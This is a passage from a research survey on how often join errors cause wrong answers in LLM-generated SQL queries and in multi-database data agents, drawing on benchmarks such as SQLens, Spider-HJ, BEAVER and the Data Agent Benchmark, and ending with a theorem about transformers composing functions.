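A model that writes a whole query has to choose the tables, link their columns and allow for values that are written differently. It must also get the filters, grouping and arithmetic right, and any mistake can make the answer wrong. Studies that count join errors separately find them in a minority of failed queries. But each study counts only some kinds of join error, and most of the models tested are no longer the best available.

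### Six kinds of join error

The shop's tables can illustrate all six:

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong columns | Orders and Payments joined on order_no = pay_id instead of order_no = order_ref | No rows |
| Invented link | Customers and Payments joined on cust_id = pay_id to total the payments from Lisbon | 55 instead of 80 |
| Missing bridge table | The same question without Orders and without any join condition, so every customer is paired with every payment | 200 instead of 80 |
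| Needless table | Customers joined to Orders to total all orders | 100, which is correct |
| Wrong join type | An inner join used to list how many orders each customer has placed | Chen, who has none, is missing |
| Row multiplication | Payments joined to total the orders from Lisbon | 130 instead of 80 |

Only the first example returns an obviously wrong result. The categories also overlap, so two reviewers could reasonably put the same failed query in different ones. For example, a model that leaves out Orders may invent a link to replace it, and an unnecessary table is harmless unless it multiplies rows.

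### A link that doesn't exist

Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *SQLENS*, describe a program that looks for errors in generated queries. Their main example is a BIRD question about a bank, which asks how many of the clients who opened accounts at the Jesenik branch were women. The model's query was essentially this:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT client.client_id)
FROM client
JOIN account ON client.client_id = account.account_id
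JOIN district ON account.district_id = district.district_id
WHERE district.A2 = 'jesenik' AND client.gender = 'Female';
```

The query returned 0, but the reference answer is 26. Both filters are wrong because the database spells "Jesenik" with a capital letter and records women as "F". With the filters corrected, the query would return 23, which is still wrong because it treats client numbers as account numbers, though the two are unrelated.

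The query counts the wrong people, but the error is hard to notice because its result, 23, is close to the correct count of 26. The counts may be close because pairing clients with unrelated accounts leaves the proportion of women and the proportion of accounts in Jesenik roughly the same.

The reference query doesn't use the account table at all:

```
SELECT COUNT(client.client_id)
FROM client
JOIN district ON client.district_id = district.district_id
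WHERE client.gender = 'F' AND district.A2 = 'Jesenik';
```

By this standard, the model made two join errors by inventing a link and including an unneeded table. Gong and colleagues add that there is no valid join path between clients and accounts. The two tables have no direct link, but another example in the same paper joins them through Disp, the bridge table that records which client holds which account. The question also asks where the accounts were opened, and the account table has its own district column. If a client's district can differ from the account's, the path through Disp fits the question better than the reference does. The model's error would then be leaving out the bridge table, and the account table would be needed.

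SQLens has a separate check for each of the two errors. The first compares every join condition with the database's declared keys and accepts it if it matches a declared link or if both columns refer to the same key. The second takes the tables whose columns the query uses for something other than joining, finds the smallest set of linked tables that connects them, and flags the query if it uses more tables than that. This check assumes that the shortest path is the right one, but the Jesenik question shows that it isn't always.

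Gong and colleagues ran the checks on BIRD queries from three text-to-SQL systems, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. These are the wrong queries that each check flagged:

| System | Wrong queries | Join condition not supported by the keys | More tables than necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIN-SQL | 835 | 1 (0.1%) | 130 (15.6%) |
| MAC-SQL | 601 | 13 (2.2%) | 61 (10.1%) |
| CHESS | 490 | 2 (0.4%) | 43 (8.8%) |

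Links that contradict the declared keys were therefore rare, at least on databases that declare them. Extra tables were more common, but they didn't necessarily cause the failures, since between 26% and 45% of the queries flagged for them were correct. Filters that matched no rows, like the two in the Jesenik query, appeared in 47% of DIN-SQL's wrong queries, 8% of MAC-SQL's and 11% of CHESS's.

An experiment with MAC-SQL's queries gives a better idea of how many failures join errors cause. When the model was told of an unsupported join condition and tried to repair the query, it fixed five queries and broke one. When it was told of needless tables, it fixed 16 and broke seven. Some queries may have been fixed in both cases, so the model fixed at most 21 of MAC-SQL's 601 wrong queries, or 3.5%. Some of the others probably had further errors, as the Jesenik query did, and sometimes the model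 failed to apply a correct suggestion.

Neither check can detect a wrong join type or a join path that uses real links but answers a different question. Both also miss row multiplication if every table in the query is needed. The 3.5% is therefore a low estimate of how many failures come from joins.

### Adding joins to the same questions

If joins are a major cause of failure, accuracy should fall as queries need more of them. Ordinary test sets are poorly suited to checking this because they contain few queries with many joins. In Spider's training set, only 60 of 7,000 queries need four or more joins.

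*HLR-SQL* (Eckmann, Urban and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set called Spider-HJ. It keeps Spider's questions but moves columns that the queries use into new tables, so that the queries need more joins. In the shop example, amount might move out of Orders and city out of Customers. The question about the Lisbon total needs one join in the original database, two if either column moves, and three if both do.

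A language model names each new table and adds three to five invented columns so that the table doesn't look artificially small. The procedure also moves up to five columns that the question doesn't need, so that the new tables don't reveal which columns matter. A program then checks that the rewritten reference query returns the same result as the original. The set has more than 20,000 questions, with an average of 5.64 joins and a maximum of 20.

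Eckmann and colleagues tested three established systems and their own, HLR-SQL, which builds a query step by step. It writes part of the query, runs it, looks at up to ten rows of the result and decides what to do next, for up to 25 steps. In another version, it can also ask a person for help, though in the experiment a second model with access to the reference query played the person. All the systems used GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024. The table shows execution accuracy in percent for DAIL-SQL, which had the best average of the three established systems, and for both versions of HLR-SQL:

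| Joins | DAIL-SQL | HLR-SQL | HLR-SQL with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 64.2 |
| 4 | 45.5 | 52.5 | 58.8 |
| 5 | 23.0 | 33.5 | 53.0 |
| 6 | 12.5 | 21.5 | 42.8 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 17.2 | 30.2 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 24.8 |
| 16 | 4.2 | 12.9 | 26.5 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 20.8 |

The paper's most striking comparison, DAIL-SQL's drop from 86.6% on Spider to 15.14% on Spider-HJ, exaggerates the effect of joins. The 86.6% comes from Spider's leaderboard, where DAIL-SQL ran on a different model. Also, most of the questions behind the 15.14% had more than five joins, because the test used about as many questions with 16 joins as with two.

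### Are the joins themselves to blame?

The decline in the table is large, and confusing questions don't explain it, because the questions in Spider-HJ are no harder to understand than the originals. But the questions with 20 joins are not the same ones as those with two. Each moved column adds one join, so a query that uses two columns can gain at most two. Only queries that use many columns can reach 16 or 20 joins, and those were probably harder to begin with. A fairer test would compare different versions of the same question, but Eckmann and colleagues report results only by number of joins.

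They suspect that other features matter too, because HLR-SQL's accuracy sometimes rises with more joins, from 15.5% at seven joins to 17.2% at eight, and from 9.0% at ten to 12.9% at 16. With about 400 questions at each level, both increases could be due to chance.

Accuracy falls unevenly as the number of joins grows. HLR-SQL's accuracy fell by an eighth between two and four joins, by more than half between four and six, and hardly at all between 10 and 20. DAIL-SQL did almost as well with four joins as with two. If each extra join carried the same risk of error, accuracy would fall by the same proportion every time, so something else must change along with the number of joins.

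Each split makes the data harder to find, because it moves a column to a table with an unfamiliar name, alongside invented columns. The model has to work out where the column went before it can join anything. The requests for help suggest that this was much of the difficulty. In a sample of 1,446 requests, 69% were about the schema, such as which table holds a film's genre. Another 22% were about writing SQL. The researchers checked 50 of these by hand, and all 50 involved a wrong join condition.

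However, the two problems are hard to separate. In one case, the model looked for flight numbers in the airlines table and got an error because no such column existed. Its next question was where the flight number was stored, but the query was missing a join to the flights table. The categories are also approximate, because another language model assigned them.

Help raised accuracy by about 20 points at five and six joins, but at 20 joins the system still failed on four out of five questions. Spider-HJ therefore shows that a small 2024 model does badly when the data for one question are spread across many tables. It doesn't show how much of the poor performance is due to the joins. Eckmann and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may do better, but they didn't test any.

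### Scores on larger and messier databases

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between the main test sets. In *BEAVER* (2024), Chen, Wenz and colleagues introduced a set of questions based on private databases, and they have since expanded it and tested it with newer models. They compare its reference queries with those of BIRD and Spider 2.0. The accuracy figures are the ones they report or cite:

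| Test | Tables per database | Words and symbols (tokens) per query | Joins per query | Functions per query | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 6.8 | 37 | 0.9 | 1.3 | About 82%, with GPT-4o |
| Spider 2.0 | 52.6 | 145 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 62.9%, with the agent ReFoRCE |
| BEAVER | 101.5 | 317 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 11.4%, with ReFoRCE and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Accuracy falls as the number of joins rises, but the queries also get longer and use more functions, and the databases get bigger. The table can't show which of these affects accuracy most.

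Data engineers and database students scored 92.96% on BIRD, according to the official leaderboard, BIRD-bench. Many of BIRD's labels are faulty, so the gap between that score and 82% is weak evidence of a difference in skill.

When *Spider 2.0* first came out, an agent using o1-preview solved 21.3% of its tasks, compared with 73.0% on BIRD. Scores on Spider 2.0 have risen a long way since then, partly because the scoring changed. Hao, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *Text-to-SQL as Dual-State Reasoning* that their system, DSR-SQL, using DeepSeek-R1, scored 35.28% on Spider 2.0-Snow with the old official script and 52.83% with the new one. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, also warns that leaderboard results change as it updates the questions. The 62.9% is one method's score at one time, so better systems may well exist.

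BEAVER remains much harder. It has 9,128 questions on 812 tables from a university, a research laboratory's computing cluster and a housing management system. Of the questions, 254 come from real query logs and reports. GPT-5.2 drafted the rest by combining patterns from the real queries, and experts checked the drafts. Across seven models, ReFoRCE averaged 8.2% on the real questions and 9.5% on the synthetic ones, so unnatural synthetic questions don't explain the low scores. With GPT-5.2 alone, ReFoRCE scored 10.8%.

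One question in BEAVER asks which courses use the rooms in a particular building. To answer it, a model must match FCLT_ROOM_KEY in the table of rooms to MEET_PLACE in the table of courses. This join is difficult because the column names have nothing in common and the database declares no link between them. There are also many possible joins to choose from, since the average table in BEAVER can be joined to 9.8 others, compared with 2.5 in BIRD. But the join isn't the only difficulty, as the model must also discover that the building's number is 32 and write more than 100 lines of SQL.

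When Chen and colleagues separated the questions by type, ReFoRCE was much less accurate on those that required complex queries. It averaged 32.0% on questions that required knowledge of the organisation but only a simple query, and 7.2% on questions that required a complex query but no such knowledge. Both groups use the same databases, with the same cryptic names and undeclared links, so undeclared links alone don't push accuracy down to 10%. This comparison doesn't isolate joins either, because the complex queries combine several smaller ones, which adds nesting as well as joins.

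Newer results are not much different. *Beyond the Harness* (Gwimm and Eisenach, August 2026) reported that its best system, which used past queries and summaries of how people had used each table, correctly answered 27 of 300 BEAVER questions (9.00%). The comparable baseline answered 19 (6.33%), and the difference could be due to chance. Unlike ReFoRCE, the model wrote each query in one go and couldn't explore the database first.

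Eckmann and colleagues got 10.84% on an earlier version of BEAVER with HLR-SQL and GPT-4o mini. The original published result for GPT-4o on that version was 0%. Their score isn't comparable to the similar score for ReFoRCE with GPT-5.2, which comes from a later version of the test.

### When the model receives the right joins

BEAVER's annotations make a more direct experiment possible. For each question, people recorded the necessary tables, join conditions and columns, as well as facts about the organisation and a breakdown of the question into steps. Chen and colleagues could therefore score the join conditions separately, and could also include the correct ones in the prompt. These are ReFoRCE's averages over the seven models:

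| Information in the prompt | Execution accuracy | Table F1 | Join-condition F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 9.5% | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Tables, joins and columns | 18.9% | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| All annotations | 25.9% | 0.92 | 0.76 |

Without annotations, the join score is low, and the other three methods scored slightly lower, at 0.31 to 0.34. Wrong joins are common in these queries, but the score understates how well the models link columns, for two reasons.

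First, a query can't contain the right join if it leaves out one of the tables. If a query has a 70% chance of including any given table, and misses are independent, it includes both tables in a join only about half the time. Missing tables alone could therefore hold the join score to around 0.5. Models also miss tables outside BEAVER. In Gwimm and Eisenach's baseline setup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used only 71% of the necessary tables on 517 queries from a large online retailer.

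Second, join-condition F1 was only 0.72 even when the prompt contained the correct join conditions. Some models may have ignored them, but the score also drops when a correct query uses different conditions from the reference.

When annotations gave ReFoRCE the right tables, joins and columns, its accuracy doubled, but it still failed on 81% of the questions, down from about 90%. So errors in these three areas were the only obstacle in roughly a tenth of the original failures, and joins can account for only part of that tenth.

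Joins may also have been wrong in some of the other nine-tenths, because a query with a wrong join and a wrong grouping still fails after someone corrects the join. With every annotation in the prompt, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 30.1%, so most questions evidently required something beyond the annotations. Chen and colleagues didn't measure the effect of the join annotations alone.

### Queries that run but return the wrong answer

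*RDL-Bench* (Cheng and Luo, October 2026) shows how often databases fail to detect mistakes in queries. Cheng and Luo collected seven real databases on subjects such as online shopping, sport and medicine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the questions, and a researcher checked each one. Of the 4,040 questions, 3,081 are about the existing data, and the rest ask for predictions, which are a different task.

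On the questions about existing data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.49 when given only the question and the schema. Cheng and Luo call this the best result, but their table lists 0.53 for CHESS and 0.51 for XiYanSQL-32B, a model specialised in SQL.

Of Claude's queries, 94.7% ran without an error, but only 52.1% of those returned exactly the right result. So about 49% of all its queries were right, 45% ran but gave a wrong result, and 5% didn't run. About nine in ten failures therefore produced no error.

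Cheng and Luo list wrong joins among the causes of these failures, along with misread schemas, wrong filters and wrong aggregation, but they don't say how many failures each one caused. When they added sample rows from tables up to two links away, Claude's average fell slightly, to 0.47, so a shortage of examples from linked tables was probably not the main problem.

Part of the low average may come from how answers are scored rather than from how well models query databases. Claude scored 0.76 on questions whose answer is a single value and 0.83 on yes-or-no questions, but 0.01 on questions that ask for a ranking. No method scored above 0.05 on rankings. Sorting a result takes one line of SQL, so it would be strange if a model that usually finds the right value could almost never sort a list. More likely, the format of the answers doesn't match what the scoring program accepts. Rankings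 must make up a substantial share of the questions, perhaps a fifth or more, to pull the average down to 0.49.

Some evidence suggests that questions on several tables are harder. DIN-SQL, using Claude, scored 0.49 on questions that involve totals, counts or comparisons, but 0.25 on those in the "relational reasoning" category. That category includes nested queries and operations that combine or subtract whole sets of rows, as well as multiple joins, so joins may not account for all of the difference.

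### What reviewers find in the failed queries

The remaining way to measure the role of joins is to read the failures and classify them. Chen and colleagues did this for 275 wrong queries on BEAVER, all written with every annotation in the prompt:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Grouping or sorting | 22.8% |
| Advanced functions | 14.2% |
| Wrong columns selected | 12.5% |
| Wrong tables selected | 11.8% |
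| Join condition or join type | 10.9% |
| Missing filter | 10.6% |
| Breaking the question into steps | 7.7% |
| Wrong value in a filter | 7.4% |
| Duplicate or missing rows | 2.1% |

Joins account for about a tenth of the errors. Some of these errors concern the join type, such as an inner join that discards unmatched rows the answer should include. The models were given the correct join conditions, so this sample probably contains fewer wrong conditions than queries written without help. But the annotations also removed many errors of other kinds, so without them the share of join errors could be higher or lower.

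The table may count some row multiplication under other categories, since a reviewer might label a join that repeats rows and inflates a total as a grouping error or a failure to remove duplicates. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of queries out of 275, so they are probably shares of all errors found, with some queries containing more than one.

DSR-SQL failed on 70 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions that had public reference queries. Hao and colleagues recorded every error in each failed query because one mistake often led to another. For example, a model that misunderstood the question would then choose the wrong table.

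The paper puts join errors in two categories. A wrong join type counts as a logic error, and logic errors made up 27.11% of the total. A wrong join path or a missing bridge table counts as an error in linking the question to the schema. Each category also includes several errors unrelated to joins, such as taking the logarithm of an average when the field's convention is to average the logarithms. The written analysis doesn't give a combined share for joins.

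Misunderstanding what the user wanted accounted for another 26.22% of errors. These two percentages correspond to 61 and 59 errors out of 225, which would mean about three errors per failed query. With that many, it is often unclear which one caused the failure. Some of the 70 queries counted as failures may not be failures, since Jin and colleagues found faults in most of the examples with public references.

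### What share of failures is due to joins?

For BEAVER, the best available figure is that joins account for about a tenth of the errors that remain when the model has every annotation. For BIRD, repairing the two kinds of join error that SQLens can detect corrected 3.5% of one system's wrong queries. Averaging the two figures would be meaningless because the first is based on errors that reviewers saw and the second on queries that a repair made correct.

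The true share on BIRD is probably higher than 3.5%, because SQLens misses several kinds of join error. On databases like BEAVER's, a majority of queries written without help may well contain a wrong or missing join, given a join-condition F1 of 0.36. But most of those queries also have other faults, and many lack the join only because they lack the table. Repairing only the joins would probably correct less than a tenth of the queries, since adding the right tables and columns as well corrected only about a tenth.

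None of these studies directly measured how many failures are caused by joins. That would require taking a large set of failed queries with checked references, replacing only the joins with correct ones, and counting how many queries then return the right answer. The studies also tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has since been overtaken, and better models could reduce join errors faster or more slowly than other errors.

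## How do agents fare when the data sit in several databases?

A database can join only the tables it can read. If the shop kept Customers in PostgreSQL and Orders in a separate SQLite file, neither system could run the query for the Lisbon total, because each would lack one of the tables. If the payments were in MongoDB, an SQL query wouldn't work on them, because MongoDB uses a different query language. Some software can run one query across several systems, but someone has to set it up, and the keys still have to match.

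Without such software, an agent has to do the join itself. For the Lisbon total, it would query PostgreSQL for the customers in Lisbon and SQLite for the orders. It would then load both results into a Python program, match client to cust_id, and add up the amounts. If the two systems write customer numbers differently, the program must clean them before matching. The agent can also make mistakes that don't arise with a single query, such as fetching only the first few hundred rows of a table before matching them.

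The Data Agent Benchmark, by Ma and colleagues, tests agents on data spread across several databases. They studied six companies that were building data agents, then used public data to recreate the main difficulties those companies faced. The latest version has 104 questions on 17 datasets, stored in PostgreSQL, SQLite, MongoDB and DuckDB. Every question involves at least two databases, and one dataset about customer relations spans six. In 73% of the questions, the agent must reconcile keys that don't match, and in 84% it must extract facts from free text. Answering 62% of the questions requires specialist knowledge, such as which share prices to use when measuring volatility.

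### Matching books to their reviews

One dataset has a table of books in PostgreSQL and a table of reviews in SQLite. In the original data, both tables used the same book identifiers. Ma and colleagues gave the identifiers a different column name and prefix in each table:

| | Books (PostgreSQL) | Reviews (SQLite) |
|---|---|---|
| Column name | book_id | purchase_id |
| Example value | bid_123 | bref_123 |

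An exact join on these columns returns no rows, and the name purchase_id is misleading because the column doesn't identify a purchase. The columns for publisher, publication date and language were also deleted, after GPT-4o had written those facts into sentences in a text column called "details".

One question asks for every book in English that is listed under "Literature & Fiction" and whose ratings average exactly 5.0, the maximum. An agent can get the books from PostgreSQL, check their categories, and search the details column for the language. It can then have SQLite compute the average rating for each purchase_id. In Python, the join itself takes three lines:

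```
books["key"] = books["book_id"].str.removeprefix("bid_")
ratings["key"] = ratings["purchase_id"].str.removeprefix("bref_")
joined = books.merge(ratings, on="key")
```

The only step left is to keep the books with an average of 5.0. SQLite has already reduced the reviews to one row per book, so the join can't multiply rows.

In the main test, agents also receive a description of the databases and a file of hints. For the book data, agents learn from the description that purchase_id links to book_id, and from the hints that the formats differ. With this help, each of the three agents tested got 14 of 15 attempts right (three questions, five attempts each). Without the description or the hints, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 15 right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 11. So these agents can usually find a renamed key and remove a fixed prefix without this help.

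### Award numbers with different errors in each table

The usaspending dataset, which covers US government contracts, is harder because its award identifiers contain errors that vary from row to row. Ma and colleagues swapped look-alike characters, such as 0 and O, 1 and I, or 5 and S, with a probability of about 10% per character. They did this separately in the contracts and recipients tables, so the same award can have different errors in each. For example, award 51005 might appear as S1005 in one table and 51OO5 in the other.

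An exact join would still find some matches. For each character that can be swapped, the two tables agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 if neither changed, plus 0.1 × 0.1 if both did). If an identifier has five such characters, the chance that all of them agree is 0.82⁵, or 37%. The join would return many rows but miss nearly two-thirds of the matches. This partial failure is harder to notice than the failed join on the book data, which returns no rows.

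Once an agent notices the swaps, it can undo them by writing every O as 0, every I as 1 and every S as 5 in both tables, at a small risk of confusing two different awards. Ma and colleagues also added prefixes to values, and these are harder to undo. The prefixes look like agency codes or fiscal years, such as "FY2023_", "DOD-" or "PROG/", and a coding agent made up thousands of them for each dataset so that no short rule would remove them all. Reconciling these identifiers is the same kind of work that Uber-Join does, but here the agent may first have to discover that it is necessary.

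Award amounts are also stored as text in many formats, including "1.5M", "one million five hundred thousand dollars" and "$1,050,000 + $450,000". Seven of the ten questions depend on whether an amount exceeds a threshold, so an agent can match every award correctly and still give the wrong answer if it misreads an amount.

### Why 57% is not a join score

Across all 17 datasets, GPT-5.5 had a pass@1 of 57%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%. The best agent's pass@5 was only 70%. Each model ran in different software that let it call tools repeatedly, so these are scores for whole agents rather than for models alone.

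If mismatched keys were the main obstacle, agents should do worse on the nine datasets that have them than on the eight that don't. All three did better on the nine. Splitting those nine by the type of mismatch gives these average scores:

| Difference between the keys | Datasets | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed columns, fixed prefixes or abbreviations | 3 | 86% | 83% | 78% |
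| Changes that vary from row to row | 6 | 49% | 38% | 47% |
| None | 8 | 53% | 50% | 37% |

Scores are much lower where the changes vary from row to row, but they are also low where the keys already match. The groups differ in many other ways, so the table can't show how much the mismatched keys lower scores. The classification is also imperfect, since a music sales dataset counts as having no mismatched keys even though agents must work out which of its entries are the same song.

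A low score may have little to do with keys. The keys in the patents dataset need no repair, yet none of the three agents solved any of its questions in the main test. The patents give dates in many forms, such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019". The agents used regular expressions (search patterns for text) to extract the dates, but none of the patterns covered every form. In a dataset about cancer patients, an agent's pattern for "MALE" also matched the end of "FEMALE".

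### Newer scores on an older version

The highest published scores are far above 57%, but they come from an earlier version of the benchmark with 54 questions on 12 datasets. In *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension*, Torres and Mills (2026) reported a score of 94.67% that September, which put their system first among 40 leaderboard entries. The leaderboard's organisers, UC Berkeley's EPIC Data Lab and Hasura PromptQL, average the scores within each dataset before averaging across datasets, so a dataset with two questions counts as much as one with 13.

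The best agents have improved a lot on the original questions, but GPT-5.5 averages 63% on the 12 original datasets and 45% on the five newer ones. All five newer datasets have keys whose changes vary from row to row, compared with only one of the original 12. The 94.67% result is therefore weak evidence of how well agents handle the most difficult keys.

Torres and Mills trained their system to recognise the role that a column or record plays, such as "customer identifier", even when departments use different names for it. For each question, the system selects the relevant evidence and passes it to an agent running on Claude Opus 5. Without this trained part, the agent scored 84.13%, well above the 55.51% scored by the benchmark's reference agent, which used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model and better agent software therefore account for most of the improvement.

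The trained part helped most on datasets about code repositories, cancer patients and software packages. None of these has mismatched keys, so the trained part probably helped mainly with something other than repairing identifiers. In the cancer data, for example, agents had to choose among three columns that describe the type of tumour.

Patel, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?*, also found large gains from newer models on the 54-question version. They ran several OpenAI models in the same general-purpose coding agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026, scored over 35 percentage points higher than o3, from early 2025, and took about a quarter as many steps per question.

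### What changes without the hints

Ma and colleagues repeated the main test without the hints, which describe how they had altered the data. Average accuracy changed by at most four points. Removing the database descriptions as well left each agent between two and five points below its original score. But the averages hide large changes on individual datasets:

| Dataset | GPT-5.5, with → without hints | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with → without hints | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with → without hints |
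|---|---|---|---|
| Music sales | 67% → 27% | 73% → 27% | 13% → 0% |
| Civic projects | 20% → 48% | 34% → 48% | 32% → 50% |
| Government contracts | 50% → 38% | 40% → 42% | 34% → 40% |
| Average of all 17 | 57% → 58% | 52% → 48% | 48% → 50% |

Hints helped on the music data, where the agents had to identify entries for the same song. On the civic projects, all three agents did better without them. Hints can do harm partly because they cover a whole dataset, including questions to which they don't apply. On a question about sales staff, an agent had the right answer, but a hint about corrupted keys led it to assume the answer was wrong and give a different one.

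On the contract data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 53.5 tool calls per attempt with hints and 39.4 without, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 48.9 with hints and 22.7 without. According to Ma and colleagues, agents without hints never discovered the corrupted identifiers and gave wrong answers as a result. Yet Claude and Gemini scored slightly higher without the hints, and only GPT-5.5 scored lower.

Knowing about the corruption therefore didn't help two of the three agents answer more questions correctly. They may have failed to repair the identifiers, or repaired them and then misread the amounts, and the scores alone don't show which. The test is better evidence that agents don't routinely check whether a join has lost rows. Such a check would have given them a reason to look more closely at the identifiers.

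### How the wrong answers went wrong

To classify failures, two of the researchers read 30 failed attempts on the book data and drew up a list of failure types. GPT-5 then acted as a judge and applied the list to 196 wrong answers from the main test. Ma and colleagues later had GPT-5.4 judge the same answers:

| Type of failure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty implementation | 57% | 44% |
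| Wrong plan | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong data | 11% | 13% |
| No real attempt | 1% | 1% |

One of the researchers also checked 30 of GPT-5's verdicts and agreed completely with 20, partly with three, and not at all with seven. The two models agreed only moderately on the three main types of mistake, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 to 0.46, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It seems safe to conclude that agents choose the wrong data less often than they make wrong plans or implement them faultily, but the exact split between those last two is much less certain.

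Join errors can fall into any of the three main types. If an agent knows that identifiers need cleaning but cleans them badly, this counts as faulty implementation under the judge's instructions. Joining a table that doesn't represent what the question asks about counts as wrong data. In one attempt on the book data, the agent fetched only 200 reviews and 500 books before combining them, so most possible matches were missing. Ma and colleagues class this as a wrong plan. The 57% for faulty implementation also includes arithmetic mistakes and bad text patterns, so it can't be used to estimate join errors.

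Patel and colleagues have a separate failure category for mismatched entities, join keys and identifiers. They report that this category, misread questions and wrong data sources together made up over 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on two benchmarks, but that total doesn't show how many failures came from keys. GPT-5.6 Sol also classified the failures, so a misunderstanding that caused a failure could also have affected how the model labeled it.

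Agents may also fail to react when a join goes wrong. *Evals for Data Agents* (Husain, 2026), which summarises a talk by Shreya Shankar, one of the benchmark's creators, reports that agents in the study often wrote a plan first and kept to it even after the data contradicted it. This is particularly risky with mismatched keys, because the first sign of trouble is often a join that returns too few rows partway through the work.

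### When the agent must also choose the databases

The Data Agent Benchmark gives agents only the databases for the dataset in question. In a large company, an agent may first have to find the right ones. *DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, October 2026) tests this with 815 tasks built from Spider, BIRD and the newer LiveSQLBench. For each task, the agent can search descriptions of between 11 and 166 databases. 618 tasks require several databases together, and 92 require only one. The other 105 are ambiguous, and the right database depends on what the user meant.

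One task asks for the types of vocals in a song that has the same title as a film. The film has a rental fee of 0.99 and fewer than three entries in the inventory. The agent must find the film's title, "Badlands", in one database and use it to search for the song in another, which is a small join on a single value.

Luo and colleagues score the choice of databases separately from the queries. An agent passes the first stage if it chooses exactly the right set of databases, with none missing and none extra. It passes the next if it also describes correctly how they fit together, which means giving the task the right type and saying which queries need results from others. To complete the task, it must also get the right result from every database. These are the shares of all 815 tasks that passed each stage in one setup where the agents could not ask the user questions:

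| Model | Right databases | Right plan as well | Right results as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% | 33% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | 56% | 31% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52% | 29% | 11% |

All four models lose the most tasks at the first stage, where they choose the wrong databases for 40% to 48% of tasks. But the final stage has the highest failure rate, at about two-thirds of the tasks with the right databases and plan.

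Most losses at the planning stage must come from models giving a task the wrong type or adding a link that isn't needed, rather than overlooking links between databases. Only 22 of the 815 tasks require passing a result from one database to another, but Claude Opus 5 loses about 200 tasks at this stage. A model fails, for example, if it doesn't label an ambiguous task as ambiguous, even if it chooses the right database.

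Some failures in the final stage come from the wording of the tasks. When the models wrote their own request for each database, 16% to 22% of the required results were correct on average. With requests written by the researchers, this rose to 34% to 44%. But some of the researchers' requests included conditions missing from the user's question, so no agent could have known to apply them.

When agents could ask one clarifying question, they chose exactly the right databases in 58–61% of ambiguous tasks, up from 18–20%. Even so, the best setup completed only 17% of all tasks.

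We can learn little from these low scores about how well agents join data across databases. In the 793 tasks where no result has to pass from one database to another, Luo and colleagues check each database's result separately. They don't score how the agent combines the results, so an agent could get full marks on those tasks without matching any rows across databases.

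## Is weak symbolic reasoning to blame?

One explanation for bad joins is that language models are weak at symbolic reasoning, which means applying exact rules to symbols regardless of what the symbols mean. A join applies such a rule. For example, the condition client = cust_id pairs a 1 only with another 1, and it would work just as well on nonsense words. Wang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for EcoTable's errors, saying that models rely on broad similarity.

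This explanation needs to be tested separately on writing queries and on answering directly from the tables. When a model writes a query, it only has to state the rule for matching rows, and the database applies that rule reliably. When it answers from the tables, it has to apply the rule to each row itself. Poor rule-following would therefore make its direct answers unreliable but could have almost no effect on its queries.

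### A join as two lookups

Finding the city for order 102 takes two lookups. The order's client is customer 1, and customer 1's city is Lisbon. If g maps an order to its customer and f maps a customer to a city, the answer is f(g(102)). This is function composition, which means applying one function to the result of another.

A join on a foreign key does the same for every order at once. This counts as function composition because each order has exactly one customer. Going from customers to orders doesn't count, since Ana has two orders and a function can return only one value. The Lisbon total also needs more than composition, because after finding the city for all three orders, a reader has to keep the Lisbon ones and add their amounts. So a model has to be able to compose functions to join tables, but even one that composes them perfectly could still get the total wrong.

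### What a single layer cannot do

Most large language models are transformers, which represent each token of the text as a list of numbers and update these lists in a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head computes a weighted average of information from the other tokens.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that one such layer can't reliably compose two functions if the functions are large enough. In their set-up, the prompt lists every value of g and f and then asks for f(g(x)) for one particular x. With n possible values at each stage, the layer can't always be right if

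H × (d + 1) × p < n × log₂ n

Here H is the number of heads, d is how many numbers each head outputs, and p is the number of bits per number.

Both sides of the comparison are measured in bits. A single layer does the two lookups at the same time, so it has to pass on information from the customer rows before it can use the order row to identify the right customer. That information must therefore include every customer's city, which takes n × log₂ n bits for n customers with n possible cities each. But each head passes on only a weighted average, which amounts to d numbers plus one for the total weight.

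As an illustration, take a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number. The left side is 66,048 bits, and the right side overtakes it at about 5,300 customers. The theorem also gives a minimum error rate:

(n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p) / (3n log₂ n)

With 10,000 customers, this layer would give a wrong answer at least 17% of the time, averaged over random functions and questions. The figure depends on that randomness. If every customer lived in Lisbon, the layer would need to pass on almost no information from the rows.

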